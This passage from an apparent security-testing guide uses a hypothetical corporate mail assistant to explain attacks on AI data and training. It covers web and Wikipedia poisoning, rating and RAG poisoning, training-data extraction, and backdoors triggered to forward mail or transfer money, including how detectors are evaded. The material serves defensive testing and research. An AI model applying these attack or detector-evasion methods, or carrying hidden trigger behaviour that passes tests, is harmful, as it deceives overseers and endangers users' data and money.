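Behavioural testers could use the same approach if they sorted failures into types. If six types of failure have each appeared once in 2,000 randomly drawn emails, the chance that the next email produces a new type is about 0.3%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses the related question of how common a category could be if it has not appeared at all. Both calculations fail when testers or attacker models choose each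 email based on the last reply. A team that wants either estimate must therefore set aside part of its budget for emails drawn by a fixed procedure, even though a guided search would probably find more failures for the same money.

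## Weak points in collecting, labelling and storing data

Testers who send requests and emails to the finished mail assistant can miss an attack that took place months earlier. Suppose a customer files forty support tickets through the web form, all repeating the same false claim about the company's refund policy, and the company later copies its old tickets into the fine-tuning data. A penetration test of the form, the server and the storage would find nothing wrong, because the customer was allowed to submit tickets and the copying program was allowed to read them. Majumdar and colleagues say that teams often do not examine their datasets and data pipelines closely until problems appear in production.

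### Names for attacks on data

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for such attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attackers partly by what they control. Some can insert or change training records, some can change documents that the model reads while it is running, and some can only send queries. The table lists the NIST terms most relevant to data, with their identifiers.

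| NIST name | Meaning | Example in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (NISTAML.013) | Corrupting the records from which a model learns | False tickets in the fine-tuning data |
| Targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024) | Poisoning that changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs | Wrong answers about one supplier only |
| Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Poisoning that plants a behaviour which appears only with a chosen signal, the trigger | Normal answers until a certain phrase appears |
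| Clean-label poisoning (NISTAML.012) | Poisoning by someone who controls the examples but not their labels | A customer writes the ticket, but support staff write the reply |
| Knowledge base poisoning (under NISTAML.015) | Corrupting the documents that a model searches for its answers | A false price list in the document store |
| Membership inference (NISTAML.033) | Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Learning that a certain person once complained |
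| Data extraction (NISTAML.038) | Getting the model to reveal private text | Recovering a phone number from an old ticket |

AI systems also inherit the ordinary weaknesses of the software supply chain. To distinguish these from weaknesses specific to AI, testers can ask whether a fault would still matter if no model used the data. An open storage bucket, a cloud folder that anyone on the internet can read or change, would expose the company's tickets with or without a model. The customer's forty tickets would only waste the support staff's time unless a model learned from them, which would make them a security problem.

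The next table follows the data through the mail assistant.

| Stage | Who can write to it | What a corrupted record can do | Would exploit testing notice? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web collection | Anyone who publishes a page, edits a wiki or buys a lapsed domain | Enter the training data of the base model | No, because the pages belong to other people | Compare each file with its hash from the time of collection |
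| Purchased or shared datasets | The publisher and its contributors | Enter fine-tuning as trusted material | Only a stolen account or a tampered download | Alter a file and see whether the import stops |
| Filtering | Staff who write the rules, and outsiders whose text trains a learned filter | Let later poison through | Rarely | Plant marked records |
| Labels and ratings | Annotators, support staff, every user with a rating button | Teach the model to prefer wrong answers | No | Send many ratings from one test account |
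| Storage and versioning | Engineers and service accounts | Replace data that has already passed every check | Yes, if the access rights are wrong | Compare hashes and review write permissions |
| Document store | Employees, and outsiders whose mail or files the company indexes | Cause a wrong answer the same day, without any training | Only if someone has more rights than intended | Plant a false document in a copy of the store |

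### Web pages that change after collection

The company inherits whatever web pages its supplier collected to train its base model. Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do it.

The first weak point affects datasets that consist of web addresses. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the publishers of many large image datasets release a list of addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images later. By then some of the domains have lapsed, and anyone can buy one and put a different image at the old address, where it will be paired with the original caption. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content.

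For 60 dollars, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than 1,000 dollars in total. Collecting COYO-700M had taken nearly a year, long enough for some domains to expire.

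An attacker who buys a dataset's lapsed domains can reach only people who download the data afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. Their server returned only error pages. They looked for signs of earlier attacks on two of the datasets and found none. In a local experiment, replacing 1,000 of about 400 million images made a model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases.

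The second way uses well-timed edits to Wikipedia. Developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, which Wikipedia produces twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. An attacker who edits an article just before its turn can get false text into the snapshot, where it stays even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. The copying time of article i is predictable from the previous snapshot:

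tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev),

where t₀ is the start of the new snapshot and the other two times come from the previous one. Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the corrections that volunteers make take longer than an hour, so an edit often survives for long enough.

Carlini and colleagues used the public edit history, without making any edits, to estimate that an attacker who tried once on every article could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who edited so many articles, so the percentages are more useful as estimates of the chance that a single edit succeeds. An attacker interested in one article could also try again before the next snapshot.

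### What the defences cost

The main defence against replaced images is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different hash. The publisher computes the hash at collection, and the user recomputes it after downloading to check that the two match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets added hashes made with SHA-256, a standard method, and the most popular download tool added an option to check them.

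Checking hashes also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in the dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A user who kept only images with matching hashes would have lost 62% of those still online. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match the expected hash.

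Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. They estimated that this would remove 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually revert, while a five-minute hold would remove 50%.

Neither defence is sufficient. Publishers released three large datasets without hashes in 2023, after the first version of the paper had described the attack. A hash also shows only that a file has not changed since the publisher collected it, so it will match a poisoned file if the attacker controlled the page before then.

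Lapsed domains are also a familiar problem in web security. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes how criminals registered the expired domain of an analytics service that had closed in 2014. More than 40 online shops were still loading code from that domain, and the criminals used it to steal credit card details. A shop could end the attack by removing one line from its pages. But a model trained on a replaced image keeps what it learned even after everyone has deleted the image, and the running system contains no reference to the old domain.

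### Shared datasets and filters

Suppose the company buys a collection of model customer-service dialogues to add to its own tickets, and the seller publishes a hash for each file. The hashes help only if the import program checks them, and many such programs don't. Two of the older datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied included hashes. For each dataset, they examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that checked them. Testers should change one character in a copy of a purchased file and run the normal import. The import passes if it stops and names the altered file.

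After collection, a filter removes spam, duplicates and unsuitable text. Outsiders can influence this filter if it is a learned model that keeps training on incoming data. Vassilev and colleagues describe how attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to shift its spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get through. On VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. The mail assistant's input classifier is open to the same attack if the company retrains it on messages that users mark as harmless.

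Some filters are designed to remove poisoned data, for instance by discarding records that differ strongly from the rest or make a trained model less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues report that such methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data, but less well against stealthy attacks. They also cite a theoretical result that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. A test can therefore show that a filter stops known kinds of poisoning, but not that it stops poisoning in general.

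A test with marked records could run as follows.

1. Write 59 harmless tickets that the filter ought to remove, such as near-copies of each other or tickets with invented bank details. Put a unique tag in each and keep the list of tags elsewhere.
2. Write another 59 ordinary tickets with tags, which the filter ought to keep.
3. Submit them all through the customer form, as an outsider would.
4. Search for the tags after each stage, and stop before any training starts.
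5. Delete the planted tickets and confirm that none remain.

The filter passes if it removes all of the first group and keeps nearly all of the second. Without the second group, a filter that deleted everything would pass. The number 59 comes from the same reasoning as the rule of three. A filter that catches 95% of tickets like those planted would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹), so catching all 59 is good evidence that the true rate is above 95%. This result applies only to tickets like those planted, so some testers should also read the filter's rules and try to write a false ticket that satisfies them.

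### Labels and user ratings

Developers often train a model on people's opinions of its replies. Annotators choose the better of two replies, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training then raises the probability of replies that people liked. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how someone with only an ordinary user's rights can abuse this process by getting round the restriction that users can only rate what the model has written.

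The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rates the reply as good if the model picks the false statement and bad if it picks the true one. The random choice matters because training can reinforce a reply only if the model sometimes gives it, and has little left to reinforce if the model always does. After the next round of training, the model may also prefer the false statement when someone asks a plain question.

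Hillel and colleagues simulated this on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights. The training set had 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. The model chose a false claim about an invented animal on 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of its answers contained a security flaw chosen by the attacker.

Adding clean ratings did little to reduce the effect of the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoning. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that tested only general capability after retraining would have missed the poisoning.

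The attack was much weaker in other conditions. False facts seldom appeared in open-ended answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, only 16% of the answers were false. With DPO, another training method, which uses pairs of better and worse replies, the reported figures were 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues describe these effects as comparable to the main results, which overstates them. The experiments used small models and none of the safeguards a commercial provider may have. The result on insecure code is the most worrying for a company, because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, and the attack only had to change which kind it tended to produce.

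Annotators have more power than users because they choose between replies directly. *SAFER* (2025) reports an experiment that reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the choices used to train a reward model, selecting those most relevant to safety. The reward model, which scores replies during training, became substantially worse at judging safety, but its performance on ordinary conversation did not drop much. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites earlier work in which corrupted feedback planted a jailbreak that worked on any request and larger models were not inherently more resistant.

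Random spot checks are a poor way to find a dishonest annotator. If 50 of 10,000 labels are deliberately wrong, a second person who relabels 300 at random will find one or two of them. If honest people disagree about one label in ten, those one or two will be mixed in with about 30 honest disagreements. Comparing annotators with each other within a single subject works better. If one annotator made all 50 changes among the 200 safety questions he labelled, a second person would disagree with him on about 30% of those questions, which is easy to notice because it is three times the normal rate.

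To check how user ratings are collected, testers can log in with one ordinary account, rate 200 replies on the same subject, and count how many of the ratings reach the training file. The company should set a limit in advance, and the test passes if the count stays within it. With a limit of five ratings per account on each subject, an attacker would need 20 accounts to deliver the 100 ratings that worked in Hillel and colleagues' simulation. Exploit testers can check how easily one person could open 20 accounts.

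### Storage and versioning

Exploit testers contribute most at the storage stage. They can find an open bucket, a leaked key or an account with too many rights, and the company can fix all three in the usual way. But closing the bucket doesn't show whether anyone changed the tickets while it was open, and a backup may contain the same changes. To find out, the company needs a record of what the data looked like when it was collected.

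1. When a ticket enters the collection, compute its hash and add it to a list, together with the source and the date.
2. Keep the list under an account that cannot change the tickets, and make sure that no account that can change the tickets can edit the list.
3. After each cleaning step, add the hashes of the new files and note which old file each came from.
4. Just before training, recompute the hashes of the files that the training program actually loads.

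The data pass if every loaded file is on the list and the filter's log records why any listed file was not loaded. To check the cleaning steps, testers can rerun the cleaning program on a sample and confirm that it produces the same files. They should also test the check itself by changing one character of one ticket in a copy of the data and confirming that the training program does not start.

Keeping old versions of a dataset also helps with poison forensics, a technique Vassilev and colleagues describe for tracing a model's misbehaviour back to the training records that caused it. A company can hardly do that if it has overwritten the data it trained on.

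A review of write permissions usually starts from a list of accounts, which can leave out people who are able to add data. For the mail assistant's ticket database, the list might show only two engineers and one service account. But that service account saves whatever arrives through the web form, so any of the company's customers can add text to the database. Reviewers therefore have to ask whose text each automated account copies. They then try to write a harmless marked record in each role, from customer to administrator.

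The review passes if three conditions hold. Every person or group who can add or change a record, directly or through a program, has a stated reason to do so. Nobody can change both the data and the list of hashes. Each record shows which route it came by, so the company can remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad.

### The document store

Poisoning the document store requires no training, because the model bases its answer on the passages the search returns, often the five that best match the question. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes the usual threat model, in which the attacker can add text to part of the store but does not control the users' questions. For the attack to work, the search must return the planted passage and the model must adopt its claims. The passage can contain hidden instructions, but false information is enough, such as a document about a supplier's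 supposed new bank account.

A planted passage can do damage before the model reads it, because if the search returns only five passages, each false one may push out a true one. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures the search separately, including how often it returns poisoned passages and how much of the legitimate evidence remains. In its example, the attacker can only publish a web page that repeats terms from the expected question.

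In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested the whole process with 100 questions from HotpotQA, a public set of questions about encyclopedia articles. For each question, they chose a wrong answer, planted passages supporting it, and had the model Llama 3 8B answer from the five best-matching passages. The text of the wrong answer appeared in 60 of the 100 answers with one planted passage and in 96 with five.

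Those counts overstate the attack's success, because an answer can mention a false claim in order to reject it. When one passage was planted, a language model classified 35 answers as endorsing the claim and another nine as unclear. Some of the 60 matches were also not caused by the poison. When no passage was planted, one of the defences reduced the number of matches by 13, so at least 13 answers must have contained the wrong text without any poisoning.

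The counting method also changed which defence looked best. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions among the rest. The other defence in the table was only an instruction to the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

| One planted passage, 100 questions | Answers containing the false text | Answers endorsing it, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60 | 35 |
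| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 |
| Instruction to be careful | 72 | 61 |

By the first count, TrustRAG seemed to have no net benefit, since it removed the false text from 20 answers but added it to 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read these 40 pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the additions. In the other 14, the model mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. The instruction to be careful worsened the results by both counts, which is a good reason to test such an instruction before relying on it.

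A third kind of defence looks for unusual patterns in the search scores. One such detector stopped 59 of the 60 matching answers with a single planted passage, but none with five. False passages are hard to detect as unusual when they outnumber the others. Testers who plant only one document could therefore approve a defence that fails against an attacker who plants several.

Success rates measured on small stores should also be read with caution. The main experiment in *ToxicRAG* (2026) drew its questions from two collections of 2.7 million and 5.2 million documents, but the searchable store held only 115 to 200 clean passages. A planted passage competes with far fewer others for retrieval there than it would in a company's archive. A separate experiment in the paper adds background documents.

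For the mail assistant, testers can adapt Dahal and Xiong's design. They collect 100 real employee questions, choose a plausible wrong answer to each, and plant documents supporting it in a copy of the store. They plant these through the route that requires the fewest access rights, such as an email attachment that the company indexes automatically. They ask every question four times, with and without the planted documents and with the defence on and off. For each answer, they record whether the search returned the false document, whether it still returned the correct one, and whether the answer endorsed the false claim.

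A strict pass criterion would allow no endorsements on payments or refunds with the defence on, and no loss of correct answers when the store contains no planted documents. Even if 100 questions produce no endorsements, the true rate for similar questions could be as high as about 3%. The testers should repeat the test with five planted documents per question.

### Text that comes back out of the model

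A model can also leak its training data. The company may have restricted its old tickets to the support team, but fine-tuning has left traces of them in the weights, and every employee can send questions to the model. An exploit tester who checks the ticket database will miss this leak because the database's access controls work correctly.

Membership inference is the more modest attack, since it reveals only whether a record was in the training data. That can be private in itself, for example if the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease. The simplest method relies on the fact that training lowers a model's loss on the texts it learns from. For a text of T tokens, the loss is

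loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens).

A low loss means the model predicted the text well. The attacker guesses that a text was in the training data if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on training texts. Common phrases have a low loss in any model, so better methods adjust for how predictable each text is. One such method, LiRA, trains several models with the text and several without it, then estimates which group the target model resembles more.

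Even when such guesses are right far more often than chance, they may tell an attacker little about any one person, because false alarms can outnumber correct matches. For example, if an attacker has a list of 10,000 people, 1% of whom are customers who once filed a ticket, a method that recognises 10% of those customers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 10 customers and 99 other people. About nine in ten of its flags will be wrong.

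Data extraction recovers text from a model's training data. The attacker gives the model the beginning of a likely text, collects many continuations, and uses membership inference to pick out those that probably come from that data. Vassilev and colleagues report that larger models are more susceptible to exact reconstruction, and that attackers extract more if they already know more. Researchers recovered passages of New York Times articles by starting from a single sentence and feeding each continuation back in. Some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attributed it to the wrong person. These results are from 2025 or earlier, and many concern older models, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones.

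The strongest formal protection is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. In its basic form, it guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(result in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S | D′).

A small ε gives strong protection, but the noise makes the model less accurate, so organisations often choose a large ε. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 data. By the formula, one record could make a result more than 300 million times as likely at that value, which is a very weak guarantee. The actual protection may be much better than this worst case, so Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring leakage as well as calculating it.

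Testers can do this by planting unique strings, called canaries, in the training data and later trying to recover them. For the mail assistant, the procedure might be as follows.

1. Generate 1,000 random eight-digit codes and put each into an invented ticket with the same wording.
2. Add ten of these tickets to the fine-tuning data and keep the other 990 out. Real tickets often repeat text, for instance in quoted emails, so add five of the ten once and the other five ten times.
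3. After training, compute the model's loss on all 1,000 tickets and rank the codes from the lowest loss to the highest.
4. Using the chat window alone, give the model the start of each planted ticket 1,000 times and search the replies for the code.

If the model has memorised nothing, each planted code has a one in 991 chance of ranking ahead of all 990 unused codes. The chance that at least one of the ten planted codes does so is about 1%, so the model fails the test if any of them ranks ahead of every unused code. It also fails if a complete code appears in a reply, because the chance of guessing an eight-digit code in 1,000 tries is one in 100,000.

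Researchers express the ranking as exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the planted code).

There are 100 million eight-digit codes, so a planted code has an exposure of 26.6 if it ranks first among them and about 1 if it ranks in the middle. Ranking it against 990 others takes much less computation but gives only a rough estimate.

The ranking test is more sensitive, since a model can rank a code above others long before it writes the code out. But the test needs access to the model's probabilities, which a company that rents its model may not get. A failure in the chat test is more urgent because any employee could repeat it. A pass in both tests shows that the model did not noticeably memorise random codes in ten invented tickets. A real customer's name and address may be easier to extract, especially for someone who already knows part of the ticket.

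If the test fails, the sure remedy is to remove the private text from the training data and train the model again, from the beginning or from a version saved before it was trained on the tickets. Deleting the tickets from the database does not change the existing weights. Faster methods adjust the finished weights to reduce the influence of particular records, but they offer weaker guarantees, so testers should repeat the canary test afterwards.

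## Weak points in training and in handling model weights

A corrupted example has a lasting effect because training turns it into small changes to the weights. For each example, the training program computes the model's loss and moves every weight w slightly in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η × ∂loss/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The example's text then becomes a little more probable. A single step has little effect, but if a few hundred examples link the same phrase to the same action, their steps add up.

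Suppose a contractor who prepares fine-tuning data for the mail assistant adds several hundred false examples. In each one, an email mentions an invented project name and the assistant forwards the conversation to an outside address. Ordinary emails never mention the project, so the clean examples probably do little to weaken the link between the name and the forwarding. The finished assistant works normally until someone sends an email containing the name, which is the backdoor's trigger. That email need not contain instructions, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing.

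### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 were enough.

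The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard estimate of the best amount for a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each dataset and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The intended backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

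Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is high for random text. They compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack did not work reliably on any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

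"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the experiment tested only three doses, so it can't show exactly how many documents it takes to poison a model of each size. Anthropic's charts suggest that larger models may take slightly fewer. Perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, compared with roughly 150 to 250 in the smallest.

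The pretraining result covers only a backdoor that causes a nuisance, not one that enables theft. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier research found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Anthropic adds that attackers find it harder to get any text into a chosen dataset than to produce enough of it.

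Souly and colleagues also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. This result is the most relevant to the mail assistant because it involves fine-tuning and a harmful behaviour.

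### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Later safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their models answered normally until a marker, the trigger, appeared in the prompt, and then wrote a hostile sentence. Summarising the results in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write that some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train the model on inputs that made it misbehave. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, in which case the model looks safer in tests while the backdoor remains.

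Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors deliberately and after pretraining, so the study doesn't show how often safety training would fail against poisoned data from the web. Later results are more mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued to train Pythia on clean data, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They had too few cases to say why. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved backdoor removal even though the defenders did not know the trigger.

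In a study of agents that use tools, Huang and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The backdoors made the model email an outsider, delete files or transfer money. The triggers included place names, ranges of network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. The backdoors worked almost every time the trigger was present and almost never without it.

The researchers then acted as defenders who did not know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor of their own, then trained the model to ignore it, hoping to remove the first one as a side effect. In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new action. The original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when they trained the model to carry on with the user's task despite the second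 trigger, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the trigger and refuse.

These results are encouraging for a defence that needs few resources, but they come from one fairly small model. Backdoors planted in groups of two to four were harder to remove, and the second backdoor alone erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between internal activity and behaviour. They studied models that switched language after a trigger and identified internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but turning those features off rarely stopped the switch.

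*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a multi-year programme by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, still describes the complete removal of backdoors as an unsolved problem. If the company finds a backdoor in the mail assistant, retraining from clean weights is therefore safer than training the infected model further.

### Why tests of outputs miss a trigger

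Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible sequences. At 1,000 queries a second, trying them all would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. If the model reacts only to all three tokens, a tester who gets two right sees no sign of it, just as a program that checks a password in a single step doesn't reveal that part of a guess is correct.

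Many backdoors don't require the exact trigger. Microsoft (2026) found that incomplete or altered triggers often still worked, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful replies. The next table shows how much this tolerance would help a tester who searches for the necessary tokens in the right order.

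| Correct tokens needed | Candidates | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10¹⁵ | About 32,000 years |
| Two | 10¹⁰ | About 116 days |
| One | 10⁵ | 100 seconds |

Testers can't count on finding a backdoor with a trigger that only resembles the real one. When Souly and colleagues tried similar triggers, their models mostly behaved normally. An attacker can also include similar triggers in the poisoned data, paired with normal behaviour, so that only the exact trigger works.

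The calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise the harmful behaviour, which is easy with a hostile sentence but hard with a summary that has one wrong digit in a bank account number. The trigger also need not be a fixed sequence. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose triggers are several short strings spread over a conversation, and others that become active when someone fine-tunes the model. No prompt would reveal the second kind before fine-tuning.

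Broad triggers are easier to find by accident. If the assistant misbehaves whenever an email is in formal French, an ordinary test in several languages might reveal it. Testers should vary the language, style, date, place and sender of their test emails. This takes little effort and covers conditions that a search through token sequences would miss.

### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the firm can tell an applicant how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

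The firm produces a backdoored classifier h̃ and a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test D can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier h, which means that

|P(D accepts h̃) − P(D accepts h)|

is negligibly small. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impractical amount of computing. Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions, which protect the attacker from different defenders.

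The first backdoor works for any classifier but stays hidden only from a defender who can't look inside the classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can verify. If small details of the input contain a valid signature, the classifier's answer changes. Without the secret key, a defender can't find any input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This backdoor can also survive further training by gradient descent.

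The second method hides the attacker's tampering even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. The proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including one related to those used in modern encryption.

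Neither construction concerns today's language models, and both assume that the attacker controls the training, which a customer who files tickets does not. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers or require proof that the trainer chose them honestly. Supplying the numbers would be reasonable if the mail assistant's company outsources its fine-tuning, but the company would still need a way to verify that the provider used them.

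### Why poisoned data gives the attacker less protection

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an attacker who only poisons data can't achieve the same secrecy. Suppose the trigger follows a hidden rule V, and the attacker adds examples labelled according to V to the training data. If the trained model reacts to new inputs that satisfy V, it must have learned V from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn V too. If V is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor by poisoning data.

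Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attackers' models distinguished triggers from other lists with an accuracy of 86% to 94%, and the defenders' models reached 85% to 93%. In the hard case, the rule was

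(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512,

with 16 secret numbers w. Here both sides stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

The defender needs examples of triggers, but a company that suspects nothing won't have any. Kaneko acknowledges this and treats finding them as a separate problem. One experiment used an existing search method to find examples for triggers made up of one or more strings, all of which had to appear. The method worked well for one or two strings, but most runs failed with ten.

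The argument extends to poisoned preference ratings, but not to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. So the company has a better chance against a contractor who adds false examples than against a stranger who uploads a finished model.

### How often detectors succeed

Practical detectors look for traces that a backdoor leaves in the weights or in the model's internal activity. Microsoft's scanner uses three such traces. Models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally open a chat turn and collects the text it produces. It then tests fragments of this text as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable.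 Incomplete triggers often work too, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, and the usual 95% upper bound is about 21%. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and warns that the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as insecure code. It may also work less well when an email triggers the model to forward different private messages each time.

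Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovers part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and computes a score sₜ for how strongly the difference acts on each token t. Clean fine-tunes of the same base model also produce high scores for many of the same tokens, so the method corrects for what is normal:

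zₜ = (sₜ − average of clean scores for t) / (standard deviation of clean scores for t).

On two small models, each with well under a billion weights, the token with the highest corrected score was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then defeated the method in two ways. One attack trained only layers that the method does not read and made harmless changes to some of the layers it does read. The other added a penalty to the training loss for any trace the method could detect. With this second attack, the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy did not fall.

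*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence. The scanner classified four of five altered models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models suspicious. An investigator could use it to decide which models to examine first, but a company that rejected every suspicious model would also have rejected all the clean ones in this test.

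| Detector | Needs | Backdoors found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The suspect's weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar, ordinary backdoors | The suspect, its base model and about five clean fine-tunes | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Khilar, attackers who know the method | The same | 0 of 16 and 0 of 8 | Not applicable |
| Tanveer | The suspect; a reference model helps | 4 of 5, plus 1 suspicious | None as backdoored, 17 of 17 as suspicious |

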